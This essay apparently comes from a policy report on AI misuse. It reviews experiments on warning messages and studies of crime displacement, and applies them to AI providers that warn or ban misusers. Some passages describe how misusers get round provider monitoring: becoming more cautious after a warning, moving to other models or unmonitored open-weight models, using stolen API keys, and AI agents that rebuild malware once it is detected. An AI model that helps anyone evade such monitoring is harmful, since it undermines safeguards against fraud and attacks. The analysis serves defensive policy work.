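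Wilson, Maimon and colleagues tested a blunter message in *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2015). Intruders broke into 660 decoy computers, about half of which displayed the words "This system is under continuous surveillance" and a notice that all activity was being recorded. CrimeSolutions reports no significant effect on whether intruders typed any commands during their first visit, or on whether they came back. The article also reports that the banner made intruders less likely to type commands during longer first visits. Wilson and colleagues call this "modest support" for restrictive deterrence, in which people offend less, more briefly or more cautiously but don't stop.

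The finding about longer visits needs some caution, because researchers can randomise who sees a banner but not who stays. If the banner drives some intruders away early, long visits with and without a banner involve different kinds of people, so the comparison between them is no longer randomised.

Testa, Maimon and colleagues (2017), in *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers*, looked at what intruders did after breaking in, such as moving between folders or changing who could use a file. The banner made these commands less likely when intruders had an account with limited privileges, but not when they had full administrator control. Perhaps intruders with administrator control felt safer because they could do more to hide their tracks, or perhaps they were more skilled and determined. The positive result comes from intrusions through limited accounts, which were only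 138 of the 553. The study also seems to have used the same 502 computers as Maimon's second experiment, so it adds detail more than independent confirmation.

### Why CrimeSolutions calls these banners ineffective

CrimeSolutions and the researchers mostly agree on the facts but use different standards for success. CrimeSolutions' standard is whether a banner stops intruders from using the computer any further and from coming back. Across all the intruders, the banner did neither. The researchers' standard is whether intruders do anything differently, so shorter visits count as a success.

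The question in the register is more useful to someone who owns a computer. A shorter visit is better only if the intruder does less harm, and copying a file of passwords may take a few seconds. Apart from the shorter visits, the favourable results all come from parts of the data, such as longer visits or limited accounts, so they are more likely to be due to chance.

*System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages* (Howell, Maimon and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial in China that tested whether warnings made intruders more cautious. The trial used 295 decoys on a university network, which showed intruders a moral appeal, a legal threat, an ambiguous threat or no message. The researchers expected threatened intruders to look around sooner, for example by checking who else was logged in. Among intruders who saw no message, 66 percent did this within their first two commands,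 compared with 67 to 70 percent of those who saw one. Only one of the 36 statistical comparisons was significant, and chance alone would produce about two.

This trial could easily have missed a real effect. Some intruders may not have been able to read the messages, and the analysis covered only the 478 intrusions in which someone typed a command, so it left out anyone whom a message persuaded to type nothing. Howell and colleagues also describe an earlier thesis by Jones, which used the same data and found that the moral appeal reduced the use of commands while both threats increased it. That increase is a reason not to assume that sterner warnings work better.

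Many of the intruders may have been programs, not people. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) mentions the criticism that decoy trials can't distinguish between the two. In Wilson's trial, nobody typed a command in 55 percent of the intrusions, and in China the figure was 69 percent. Some of these intrusions could have come from programs checking that a stolen or guessed password worked.

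Suppose programs make 80 of every 100 intrusions, and a banner persuades a quarter of the 20 human intruders to leave. The number of intrusions that continue would fall by only 5 percent, which a trial would probably miss. A trial could also overestimate deterrence. A program might stop when it receives text it doesn't expect, and the banner would then shorten the visit without deterring anyone.

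### Warnings before a pornography site

The same register rates warnings as effective in two Australian trials by Jeremy Prichard and others. The researchers built a working bodybuilding website, attracted young men to it with social media advertising, and placed a fake advertisement for pornography on it. Men who clicked it either went straight to a landing page or saw a full-screen warning first. The researchers then counted how many clicked "enter" on the landing page, which led only to a maintenance notice. The men didn't know they were in a study.

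The first trial, reported in Prichard, Wortley and colleagues' *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* (2021), advertised "barely legal" pornography, which served as a legal stand-in for sexual images of children. It used four warnings, about harm to viewers, harm to the women shown, police tracking of internet addresses, and possible arrest. The second, reported in Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues' *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (2022), offered free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. Its warning began "It's a crime to share sexual images of people who look under 18", and one version added an animation in which a man uploads such an image and is arrested.

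| Trial | Warning | Men | Tried to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Barely legal" site | None | 100 | 73% |
| "Barely legal" site | Possible arrest | 99 | 48% |
| Uploading images | None | 102 | 60% |
| Uploading images | Text | 177 | 43% |
| Uploading images | Text and animation | 249 | 38% |

The arrest warning reduced attempted visits to the site by about a third, from 73 percent of the men who saw no warning to 48 percent of those who saw it. By the usual confidence-interval formula, the true difference could be anywhere from 12 to 38 percentage points. People often overstate this result. For example, NSCR's *What Works in Situational Cybercrime Prevention?* (2021), a factsheet from a Dutch criminology institute, says that deterrent banners halved visits to the site. About half of the men who saw the warning did turn back, but so did 27 percent of those who saw no warning.

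Fear of arrest can't explain the whole effect. All four warnings in the first trial did better than no warning, with 38 to 52 percent of men turning back, and two of the warnings didn't mention the police. Learning that the women might be harmed may have put some men off. Others may have lost interest when they had to get past another screen. A trial could separate these explanations by showing some men a full-screen message with no warning in it.

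The second trial also had very unequal groups, with 102 men in one and 249 in another. Randomisation with equal chances would almost never produce such a difference. If the researchers didn't plan it, something removed more men from some groups than from others, and those who remained may not be comparable across groups.

Both trials also followed the men for only a few clicks, so neither shows what the men did the next day. But the effects were large and appeared in two different settings, and the researchers removed the bots they could identify. These trials are the best evidence that an online warning can make people stop.

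### Four million warnings on Pornhub

A much larger project has tried warnings on people looking for illegal material. Since February 2021, people in Britain who search Pornhub for terms that suggest an interest in child sexual abuse have seen a warning. In March 2022 the site added reThink, a chatbot that used scripted answers to direct them to an anonymous helpline. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, count 4.4 million warnings by August 2023.

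In July 2021, when Pornhub showed only the warning, about 0.101 percent of searches triggered it. A year later, with the chatbot as well, the share was about a fifth lower, at 0.080 percent. In July 2023 Pornhub switched the chatbot off for four weeks, and the share was 0.088 percent. These figures suggest that the chatbot helped, but other changes could also explain them, because the three Julys were a year apart and the wording of the warning changed twice in the two months before the chatbot went off. After the chatbot returned, the share was not significantly different from the period before the chatbot existed.

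The evaluation provides even less evidence about the effect of the warning alone, because it has no data from before the warning began. In about 82 percent of the sessions with a warning, the user triggered only one. Scanlan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people stopped, but many might have made only one such search anyway, or continued elsewhere. The data also count sessions, so someone who returns on another device looks like a new user who has never been warned.

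Very few people took up the offer of help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and received 1,656 requests for information, or about one for every 1,700 appearances. The helpline identified 68 calls and chats, from 46 people, that the project had probably prompted. Some wanted to change their behaviour, while others only wanted the staff to make the warning go away. Reaching even 46 people may be worthwhile when the possible harm is this serious and the warning costs little to display.

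Some callers panicked because they thought they would be put on a watch list or sent to prison, so at least a few people took the threat seriously, including some who said they had searched by accident. The response weakened over time, especially after the first three months. Scanlan and colleagues suspect this was because the same people kept seeing the same message, and they recommend changing it from time to time.

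### Police advertisements for would-be attackers

Police can also warn people while they are still looking for a way to commit a crime. Since early 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency has bought Google advertisements that appear when someone searches for booters, the websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. Krebs on Security (2020), a cybercrime news site, reports that the agency aims the ads at young people to warn them that using booters to harm others is illegal and can lead to prison.

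The first results, from Collier and colleagues, showed that attacks on British targets stopped growing for seven or eight months while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. But the advertisements had reached few people, appearing about 12,700 times in January 2018 and getting 517 clicks. The agency was also visiting young people who had bought attacks and inviting them to workshops, and these visits may have had more effect than the advertisements.

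Moneva and Leukfeldt tested seven later campaigns in the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland, Norway, Portugal and Sweden, from January 2021 to March 2022. Some messages said that distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks were illegal. Others appealed to players' sense of fairness, with lines such as "DDoS ruins it for everyone". The researchers compared the number of attacks in each country with the number in similar countries that had no campaign.

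Five of the seven campaigns had no significant effect. Attacks fell by 36 percent in Portugal and rose by 30 percent during the second Dutch campaign. Neither result should be taken at face value, because nobody has a good explanation for why the same kind of advertisement would have opposite effects. In Norway, Google ended the campaign early because the police had allegedly broken its advertising rules.

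These results are only weak evidence against the advertisements. The study counted attacks on victims in each country, while the advertisements reached people searching from that country. In one booter's records, only 48 percent of the attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands. If that is typical, advertisements that cut Dutch residents' attacks by 20 percent would have reduced attacks on Dutch targets by only about 10 percent. Going by the published standard errors, even the most precise of the seven comparisons could not have reliably detected a fall of less than 20 percent. So the campaigns probably didn't have a large effect on the market for attacks, but they could have had a modest one.

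The police could learn more by showing the advertisement to a random half of the people who search for booters. They would still need to find out who went on to buy an attack, perhaps from the customer databases they seize.

### Suspension warnings on Twitter

The closest comparison for an AI provider may be the Twitter experiment in *Short of Suspension*, because the threatened punishment was the loss of an account. In the summer of 2020, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues identified 27 users Twitter had just suspended and 4,327 of their followers who regularly used hateful language. They sent most of these followers one of six public warnings that they could lose their accounts too, and sent nothing to a control group.

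Over the next week, the share of warned users' tweets containing hateful language fell by 0.7 percentage points from an average of about 7 percent, or about a tenth. The average user posted about eight tweets a day, so this comes to roughly two fewer hateful tweets a week for every five people warned. Because the researchers measured a share, some of the drop could also reflect people posting more harmless tweets.

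Polite warnings reduced hateful language on Twitter the most, by 15 to 20 percent, according to NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (2021). One began "I understand that you have every right to express yourself" and went on to say that hate speech could lead to suspension. The warnings' effect was gone a month later, and the differences between the six wordings were too uncertain to say that politeness caused the larger fall.

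The researchers sent the warnings from ordinary accounts they had set up, with about 100 followers. Yildirim and colleagues expect that a warning from Twitter would have more effect, which seems likely because Twitter can suspend people. They found no evidence that anonymous users responded differently, although someone with little invested in an account should have less to fear from losing it.

### What separates the successes from the failures?

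Whether a banner works seems to depend mostly on how committed the person already is. The Australian men had only clicked on an advertisement, and could leave without losing anything. The intruders had got past a password, and leaving meant giving up a computer they already controlled. In the offender's calculation, they had already put in much of the effort and had only the gain ahead of them.

The effect of a warning's timing is hard to separate from the effect of commitment, because people warned early are usually less committed. A warning can also come so early that people may forget it before it matters. Someone who sees a police advertisement while reading about booters might not buy an attack until weeks later. The Australian warnings appeared just before the choice they were meant to influence.

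A warning should also work better if people learn something new from it. Hackers presumably know that breaking into computers is illegal, but some of the Australian men may never have considered that the pornography could be illegal. This fits Collier and colleagues' idea that news of court cases discouraged booter customers who had thought their attacks were practically legal.

There is less evidence that the threatened consequence has to be credible. Each user warned on Twitter followed someone who had just lost an account, so the threat had a real example behind it. Yet those warnings had a smaller effect than the vague Australian message that such material "may be illegal in some countries", though the experiments differ in too many other ways to compare directly. Credibility probably matters more over time, because people can learn that a warning is empty, just as they can learn that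 nobody is watching a camera.

None of these experiments varied the reader's commitment while keeping everything else the same. A researcher could do this by randomly assigning people to see the same warning before they ask for something prohibited, after their first attempt, or after their fifth.

### Warnings from an AI provider

A model's refusal is already a kind of warning, and providers also send users and business customers notices about their accounts. Anthropic's published totals of bans and appeals can't show whether such warnings work, because the totals don't separate users who had been warned from those who hadn't.

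Evidence from other settings suggests that a warning would work best on people who are curious, angry or unsure of the rules. Someone who asks for help with a cruel prank might well stop on learning that they could lose their account, but a professional fraudster probably wouldn't. A sensible first guess is that misuse among habitual misusers as a group would fall by about a tenth and that the effect would fade within a month, as it did on Twitter.

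The effect of a warning is hard to measure when it appears with a refusal, because the refusal alone may make people give up. A provider could isolate the warning's effect by randomly giving some users an ordinary refusal and others the same refusal with a notice that repeated attempts may lead to a ban. It would then count how many in each group tried again over the next three months, including through any other accounts it could link to them.

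If 20 percent of users would otherwise try again within a month, such a trial would need about 6,000 users in each group to detect a fall to 18 percent. It would need fewer than 500 in each group to detect an effect as large as the one on the "barely legal" site. Large providers ban far more accounts than that, so they should be able to find enough users.

The trial should also measure how warnings affect innocent users. If every flag in the earlier classifier example produced a warning, more than 50 innocent people would receive one for each misuser who did. Some would ignore it, but the calls from frightened people to the Pornhub helpline suggest that others would worry about the police. A provider could reserve explicit threats for cases that a person has checked and send a polite reminder of the rules in the rest.

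### Who reads a warning on an API?

When requests come through an API, there may be nobody to read a warning. The closest equivalent to a banner is an error message, or a refusal returned instead of an answer. The software may record it in a log that nobody opens, or send the request again. An AI agent can read the message, but the message won't deter the person who assigned the task unless the agent passes it on.

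An email to the account holder is more likely to reach a person, but perhaps not the one misusing the model. If a company has built a homework app on another company's model, the model provider's customer is the app company, and the misuser may be one of the app's thousands of users. The app company can pass the warning on only if it can work out which user's request caused it. To do this, it could attach a code to each request that identifies the user to the app company but not to the provider.

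Like a large reseller, the company has a strong reason to act because it could lose access, even if the misuser never hears of the warning. If the misuser has stolen an API key, the email goes to the victim, who can cancel the key.

A provider could test how much this matters by sending some accounts only an error message and others, chosen at random, an email as well. If misuse fell only on the accounts that received emails, the error messages were probably going unread.

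### What a warning gives away

A determined user also learns from a warning that the provider has noticed something. The user may respond by misusing the model more cautiously, which is a form of restrictive deterrence, and may then be harder to catch. So a warning can reduce the number of people who misuse a model and still increase the amount of misuse that succeeds.

Suppose 100 people are misusing a model, and the provider detects and blocks 90 of them, so 10 succeed. Now suppose the provider warns everyone. Thirty people stop, but the other 70 become more careful, and the detection rate falls to 60 percent. Twenty-eight people then succeed, almost three times as many as before. To keep that number from rising above 10, the provider would have to detect at least 86 percent of those who continue.

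These numbers are invented, and in practice many people would learn just as much from the refusal. The provider can also limit what it reveals by naming the rule and the possible penalty without explaining what led to the warning. This makes it harder for honest users to see what they did wrong or to argue that the provider made a mistake. An appeal to a human reviewer can help them without displaying the details in the warning.

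In the most serious cases it may be better not to warn at all. If investigators think several accounts belong to one criminal group, warning the first may lead the group to abandon the others before anyone has identified them. But if the provider lets the misuse continue while it gathers evidence, someone may get hurt. Blocking the dangerous answers with an ordinary refusal and saying nothing yet about the account would often be a reasonable compromise.

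## Does misconduct move elsewhere, on the street and between AI models?

Some misconduct does move, but on the street the amount that moves usually seems much smaller than the amount cameras prevent. Moving is probably easier online. When dark-web drug markets closed, much of the trade soon resumed on other markets. But when Reddit banned two hateful forums, many members left the site and the rest posted far less hate speech. Nobody has measured how much AI misuse moves after a provider bans accounts or tightens its monitoring. Such misuse can move, because people can download capable models and run them where no provider can watch.

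### How much of the gain moved?

According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, six of 50 camera evaluations in the 2019 review found displacement, and 15 found diffusion of benefits, meaning that crime also fell nearby. This is good evidence that cameras don't usually push all the crime into nearby areas. But the counts don't show how much crime moved, and an evaluation that found no displacement may have been too small to detect it.

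To measure the amount, evaluators can use the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ), which British crime scientists devised. It needs crime counts from three places: the area with cameras (R), a buffer area around it where crime might move (D), and a control area further away (C). The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* gives it as

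WDQ = (D after/C after − D before/C before) / (R after/C after − R before/C before)

Dividing by the control area's crime allows for changes that affected the whole town. Suppose crime falls from 100 to 70 in the camera area and rises from 100 to 110 in the buffer, while the control area has 1,000 crimes in both periods. The top of the fraction is 0.11 − 0.10, or 0.01, and the bottom is 0.07 − 0.10, or −0.03. The quotient is about −0.33, so a third of the crime removed from the camera area moved to the buffer. The two areas together still have 20 fewer crimes.

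A quotient of −1 would mean displacement cancelled the whole gain, and anything below −1 would mean crime rose overall. If crime in the buffer had fallen to 90 instead, the quotient would be +0.33, a sign of diffusion.

The quotient needs a margin of error but doesn't come with one. Chance alone typically changes the difference between two counts of around 100 by about 14, so the rise of 10 in the buffer might not be displacement. The quotient is also useless if the cameras had no effect, because the denominator is then close to zero and tiny changes in the buffer produce enormous values.

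### Why displacement is easy to miss

Crime that leaves one place may scatter over many others. Gómez and colleagues, who divided Medellín into small squares, give the example of a square with two crimes a month. If both crimes move to the eight squares around it, each gains an average of 0.25 crimes a month, an increase that is very hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

Gómez and colleagues found no significant change in crime between 120 and 300 metres from a camera, but a rise there would be hard to detect because that ring has about five times the area of the circle inside it. Crime inside the circle fell by 19 percent. If crime had been evenly spread and all of the missing crime had moved into the ring, crime there would have risen by less than 4 percent. The estimates for the ring were positive but very imprecise, and Gómez and colleagues are cautious about them.

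Crime may also move beyond the area researchers measure. *Police video surveillance and crime* (Rodriguez-Martinez and Dominguez, 2025), a draft paper on Ecuador's national camera system, found that property crime fell by about 33 percent in the city blocks that got cameras. The benefit shrank with distance, and crime increased beyond 300 metres. Overall, crime still fell by about 12 percent.

This matters for Medellín because the control group there consisted of places more than 300 metres from a camera. If crime moved that far, it raised the count in the control group and made the cameras look more effective than they were. But Ecuador's cameras can see up to 300 metres and Medellín's only about 120, so offenders in Medellín may not have needed to move as far to avoid being seen.

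A reanalysis of a well-known policing study shows how much the choice of control group can matter. After a terrorist attack in Buenos Aires, police guarded certain blocks, and those blocks had less car theft than others in the same neighbourhoods. *Do Police Reduce Crime* (2013) separated the nearby comparison blocks from the more distant ones. Theft rose on the nearby blocks relative to the guarded ones, but the guarded and distant blocks had indistinguishable rates. So the guards may have looked effective mainly because thieves moved to the nearby blocks.

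### Pickpockets in the Stockholm subway

Stockholm is the clearest case of local displacement among the natural experiments. Priks (2015), in *The Effects of Surveillance Cameras on Crime*, analysed 17 central and 80 suburban subway stations that got cameras between 2006 and 2008. Signs at the entrances and on the platforms announced the cameras. When someone phoned to report a crime, officers at an existing call centre could look at the pictures and send guards.

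The 25 percent fall in crime at the central stations meant about 34 fewer crimes per station a year. Pickpocketing fell by about 23 percent, while assaults did not clearly change. Priks suggests that crime fell only at the central stations because organised pickpockets work mostly in the centre, or because guards can arrive sooner there, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

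Just outside the central stations, where the rules did not permit cameras, recorded crime rose by about 130 percent, which was only about four more crimes per station a year because the base was about three. Priks estimates that the cameras deterred 575 crimes a year inside the stations and that 75 of them moved outside. Priks puts the displaced share at 15 percent, although 75 is 13 percent of 575.

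Pickpocketing outside the stations rose by about 300 percent, but the base was so small that this was an increase of just 12 incidents a year. Gómez and colleagues cite this percentage to support their statement that most property crime moved outside, but Priks did not find this.

Even the 15 percent figure is uncertain. The data on crime outside the stations contained only 1,003 incidents, and the overall rise at the central stations was statistically significant only when the analysis gave busier stations more weight.

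The true share could also be higher. Priks counted a crime as outside a station only if the police report mentioned the station along with words such as "bus stop" or "next to", so thefts by a pickpocket who moved to a department store would not be counted. According to the Swedish police, gangs that travel between countries commit many of these thefts, and some may have gone to another city. Priks's estimate of about $2,000 for each crime prevented assumes that no crime moved beyond the station entrances. It is based on 500 fewer crimes a year at a cost of $1 million. If 250 of those 500 crimes had moved to places Priks did not count, the cost would be $4,000 for each crime prevented.

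### How the Montevideo result changed

Montevideo is the case people cite for complete displacement. Its police began installing cameras in 2013 and were monitoring 277 of the city's 10,868 street segments by the end of 2014. Staff at a monitoring centre could call a patrol, which took about five minutes on average to arrive.

Alexandrie reports that crime elsewhere in the city cancelled the whole gain. That finding comes from a 2016 draft by Ignacio Munyo and Martín Rossi, who later reached a different conclusion.

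| Version | Monitored streets | Unmonitored parts of the city |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 draft | 28% less crime | Crime rose enough to cancel the gain |
| April 2018 draft | 19 to 30% less crime | 18% less theft and robbery |
| 2020 article | About 20% less crime | No evidence of displacement |

The comparison probably explains the reversal. *Police-Monitored Cameras and Crime* (Munyo and Rossi, 2018) compared Montevideo with the rest of Uruguay, where the city's cameras were unlikely to affect crime. Such a comparison can make an increase in crime look like a decrease. Suppose crime in the unmonitored parts of the city rises from 100 to 110, which looks like displacement. If crime in the rest of the country meanwhile rises from 100 to 134, the unmonitored parts have 18 percent less crime than expected, which looks like diffusion.

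It's hard to be sure, because Alexandrie gives few details of the 2016 method, and the catalogue entry for Munyo and Rossi's 2016 working paper now shows the later abstract.

The later analysis has a different problem. An 18 percent fall seems too large to be a side effect of the cameras. The figures in the 2018 draft imply that 14 police districts in Montevideo had no cameras and that each had about 33 fewer thefts and robberies a month than expected, or about 470 in total. The estimates for the monitored streets amount to only about 90 to 150 fewer crimes a month. Cameras are unlikely to prevent three times as many crimes in districts without them as on the streets they cover.

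Something else probably reduced crime across the city. In those years the government raised police pay, hired more officers, and improved their training and equipment. If these reforms helped Montevideo more than the rest of the country, their effect would look like the cameras' benefit spreading to areas without them.

The reforms could also have masked displacement. If every crime the cameras prevented had moved to the 14 unmonitored districts, each district would have gained only about 7 to 11 crimes a month. The standard error of the estimate for those districts was 12, so the study could not have detected even complete displacement.

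Munyo and Rossi (2020) no longer mention positive spillovers in their abstract and say only that they found no evidence of displacement. That is a fair statement of the result, but it doesn't show that no crime moved. CEBCP's *Micro Places*, an American register of policing research, still lists the 18 percent fall among the article's findings, as possible diffusion. In their summary for economists, Munyo and Rossi add that the fall on monitored streets reflects the combined effect of the cameras and extra police presence.

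When police in Montevideo began responding faster, some offenders may also have switched from theft to robbery, which is quicker but more violent, according to *Segunda parte teoria economica del crimen el caso de Montevideo*, a blog post from the Inter-American Development Bank. The bank was still studying this and offered it only as an observation. If the observation is correct, the number of crimes could have fallen while the harm to victims grew.

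### Why many offenders stay put

An offender who gives up one opportunity will move to another only if it is nearly as good. Street offenders tend to work in places they know, near where they live or spend their time. If they go to another neighbourhood, they have to travel, are less familiar with the escape routes and are more likely to stand out, so some crimes no longer seem worth committing.

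Whether crime moves elsewhere depends on the type of crime. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2017), a study of a large policing experiment in Bogotá, connects displacement to how closely a crime is tied to a particular place. Someone who steals phones can do it wherever there is a crowd, but a fight between two men outside a bar is unlikely to move to another street.

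Whether crime moves elsewhere also depends on whether another target will do. The European Union required engine immobilisers in new cars. Munyo and Rossi cite a study by van Ours and Vollaard, which found that thefts of those cars fell but some thieves switched to older, unprotected ones. A thief who wants to get home can take an older car instead, but that won't do for a thief who exports expensive cars.

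Most of these obstacles are much smaller for someone who misuses AI. They can switch to another model in a few clicks and give it the same instructions. A new account may require a phone number or payment card, and software built around one model may need changes. But Nimmo and colleagues report that the groups OpenAI banned were mostly adding AI to their existing ways of working rather than building new ones around it. Such a group can probably replace one model with another without changing much else.

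Diffusion of benefits may also be weaker online, because people have less doubt about where the surveillance stops. Someone who runs a model on their own computer knows that no AI company is reading the conversation.

### Drug markets and banned forums

Researchers have measured online displacement more directly for other kinds of misconduct. In November 2014, an international police operation called Onymous closed several dark-web drug markets. *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) found that the operation's effect was limited and temporary. Many dealers retired soon afterwards, but prices did not rise, which suggests that the remaining dealers could easily meet demand.

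*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy et al., 2020) used bitcoin payments to study 24 unexpected market closures. Most of the users who moved went to a single other market, usually the one with the most trade, and their trading soon recovered. The study concentrated on people who moved, so it provides less evidence about how many gave up. Some of the markets also closed because their operators stole the customers' money, and those closures gave users no new reason to fear the police.

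Banning forums seems to have worked better. In 2015 Reddit closed two large forums, one for mocking fat people and one for racism. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) found that more members than expected stopped using Reddit, and that those who stayed reduced their hate speech by at least 80 percent. The other Reddit forums they joined did not become more hateful. But the study covered only Reddit, so some of those who left may have continued on other sites.

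*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) followed two other communities that moved from Reddit to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Both new sites had fewer posts, active users and newcomers, but members of one community, a group of Donald Trump's supporters, showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation than before. Misconduct can therefore become more extreme even as it shrinks.

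AI misuse probably resembles the drug trade more than the forums. Forum members want an audience, so a new site isn't worth much to them until enough other people have moved there. A fraudster only needs one model that works, just as a drug buyer only needs one market. Moving may be even easier for the fraudster than for a drug seller, who leaves customer reviews behind.

### Misusers who return or use several models

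The companies' threat reports show that some misusers come back and some use more than one company's models. Nimmo and colleagues report that "Stop News", a covert propaganda operation probably from Russia, returned and used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. A group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT for phishing and malicious software, and asked it how to automate more of that work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI could not confirm whether they did so.

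The most suggestive case is an operation that OpenAI disrupted in 2024 and called "A2Z". The following year Anthropic disrupted a propaganda operation and published details that OpenAI used to link it to the same actor. The ban may have driven the actor from ChatGPT to Claude, but the actor could also have been using both all along. Many legitimate users use one model for text and another for video, so using several models isn't in itself evidence of displacement.

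Two AI companies could measure displacement by comparing their records. The first could give the second coded versions of the phone numbers or payment details on accounts it had just banned. If 2 percent of these matched active accounts at the second company in the month before the ban and 10 percent did in the month after, some banned users had probably moved. They would also need to check a sample of ordinary accounts, because the number of people using both services may be growing anyway. Since some bans are mistakes, the second company shouldn't treat a match as proof of misuse.

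Misusers can also change their methods while keeping the same model. Anthropic describes a suspected Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, and automatically rebuilt the malware if they had. A burglar who has to learn a new method may decide it isn't worth the trouble, but here software did most of the adapting, so AI may make displacement easier.

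### Three weeks with a stolen key

Misuse can also move onto an innocent customer's account. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used a stolen API key for about three weeks. In that time, according to Anthropic, they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued an attack on a nonprofit organisation they had already breached.

Three weeks is a long time for attackers like these. In another of their intrusions, they went from one stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. If providers and customers could find stolen keys within three days, the thieves would have time for fewer attacks, but they could still complete the first one.

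Stolen keys also weaken the case for identity checks, because the thief uses an account whose owner has already passed any checks. Stricter checks could make stolen keys more valuable and so lead to more thefts. The checks would still deter people who have neither the skill to steal a key nor the contacts to buy one.

### Models that no provider watches

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. The model's maker then can't see their requests or close their accounts. The forum users who told one another they preferred such models for privacy were accepting a weaker model in exchange.

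That sacrifice is now fairly small. In December 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were some months behind the best closed ones.

A developer could try to make an open-weight model less useful to attackers by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. Suppose this cuts the share of hacking tasks a new model can complete from 80 to 60 percent. The filtered model fails twice as many tasks, but it can still complete three quarters of the tasks the unfiltered version could. If the developer's previous model completed only 20 percent, attackers who download the new one are still far better off than before.

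Filtering still has an effect when someone runs the model privately, which is an advantage over monitoring. That effect may not last, though, because people can train a downloaded model further.

Misuse that moves to an open-weight model can sometimes still be monitored. The largest of these models need much more computing power than a home computer has, so many people use them through a hosting company. That company can check requests and ban users, much as OpenAI does. Whether it does so may matter more than whether the model's files are public.

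### Is a weaker substitute still an improvement?

Even if most misusers move, monitoring can reduce harm when the alternative is weaker, slower or more expensive. Suppose 100 people plan to commit fraud with a closed model and 80 would succeed. Monitoring drives all 100 away, and 30 give up while 70 switch to an open-weight model, with which only half succeed. Successful frauds fall by more than half, from 80 to 35.

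Switching to a weaker model reduces the harm from some tasks more than others. Many open-weight models can write a convincing scam message, so a scammer loses little by switching. An attacker who needs the best available model to find a new flaw in well-protected software loses more, at least for a few months. In that time, defenders can use the stronger closed models to find and fix some of the same flaws.

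This argument assumes that the closed model would have helped the misuser. Suppose instead that 100 people attempt fraud with it, and its safeguards already stop 90 of them. If all 100 leave because of a threatening warning, and 20 switch to an open-weight model where half of them succeed, there are still 10 successful frauds, and the provider has lost its chance to identify the people responsible. If 30 switched, there would be 15 successful frauds, more than without the warning.

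In general, driving misusers away reduces successful frauds only if the share who move, multiplied by their success rate elsewhere, is lower than their success rate if they stay. Some will leave after a refusal even without a warning, which makes the difference between the two smaller. A provider can estimate the success rate on its own model by submitting test cases. To estimate how many people move and how often they then succeed, it would need help from other providers, hosting companies or researchers who interview misusers.
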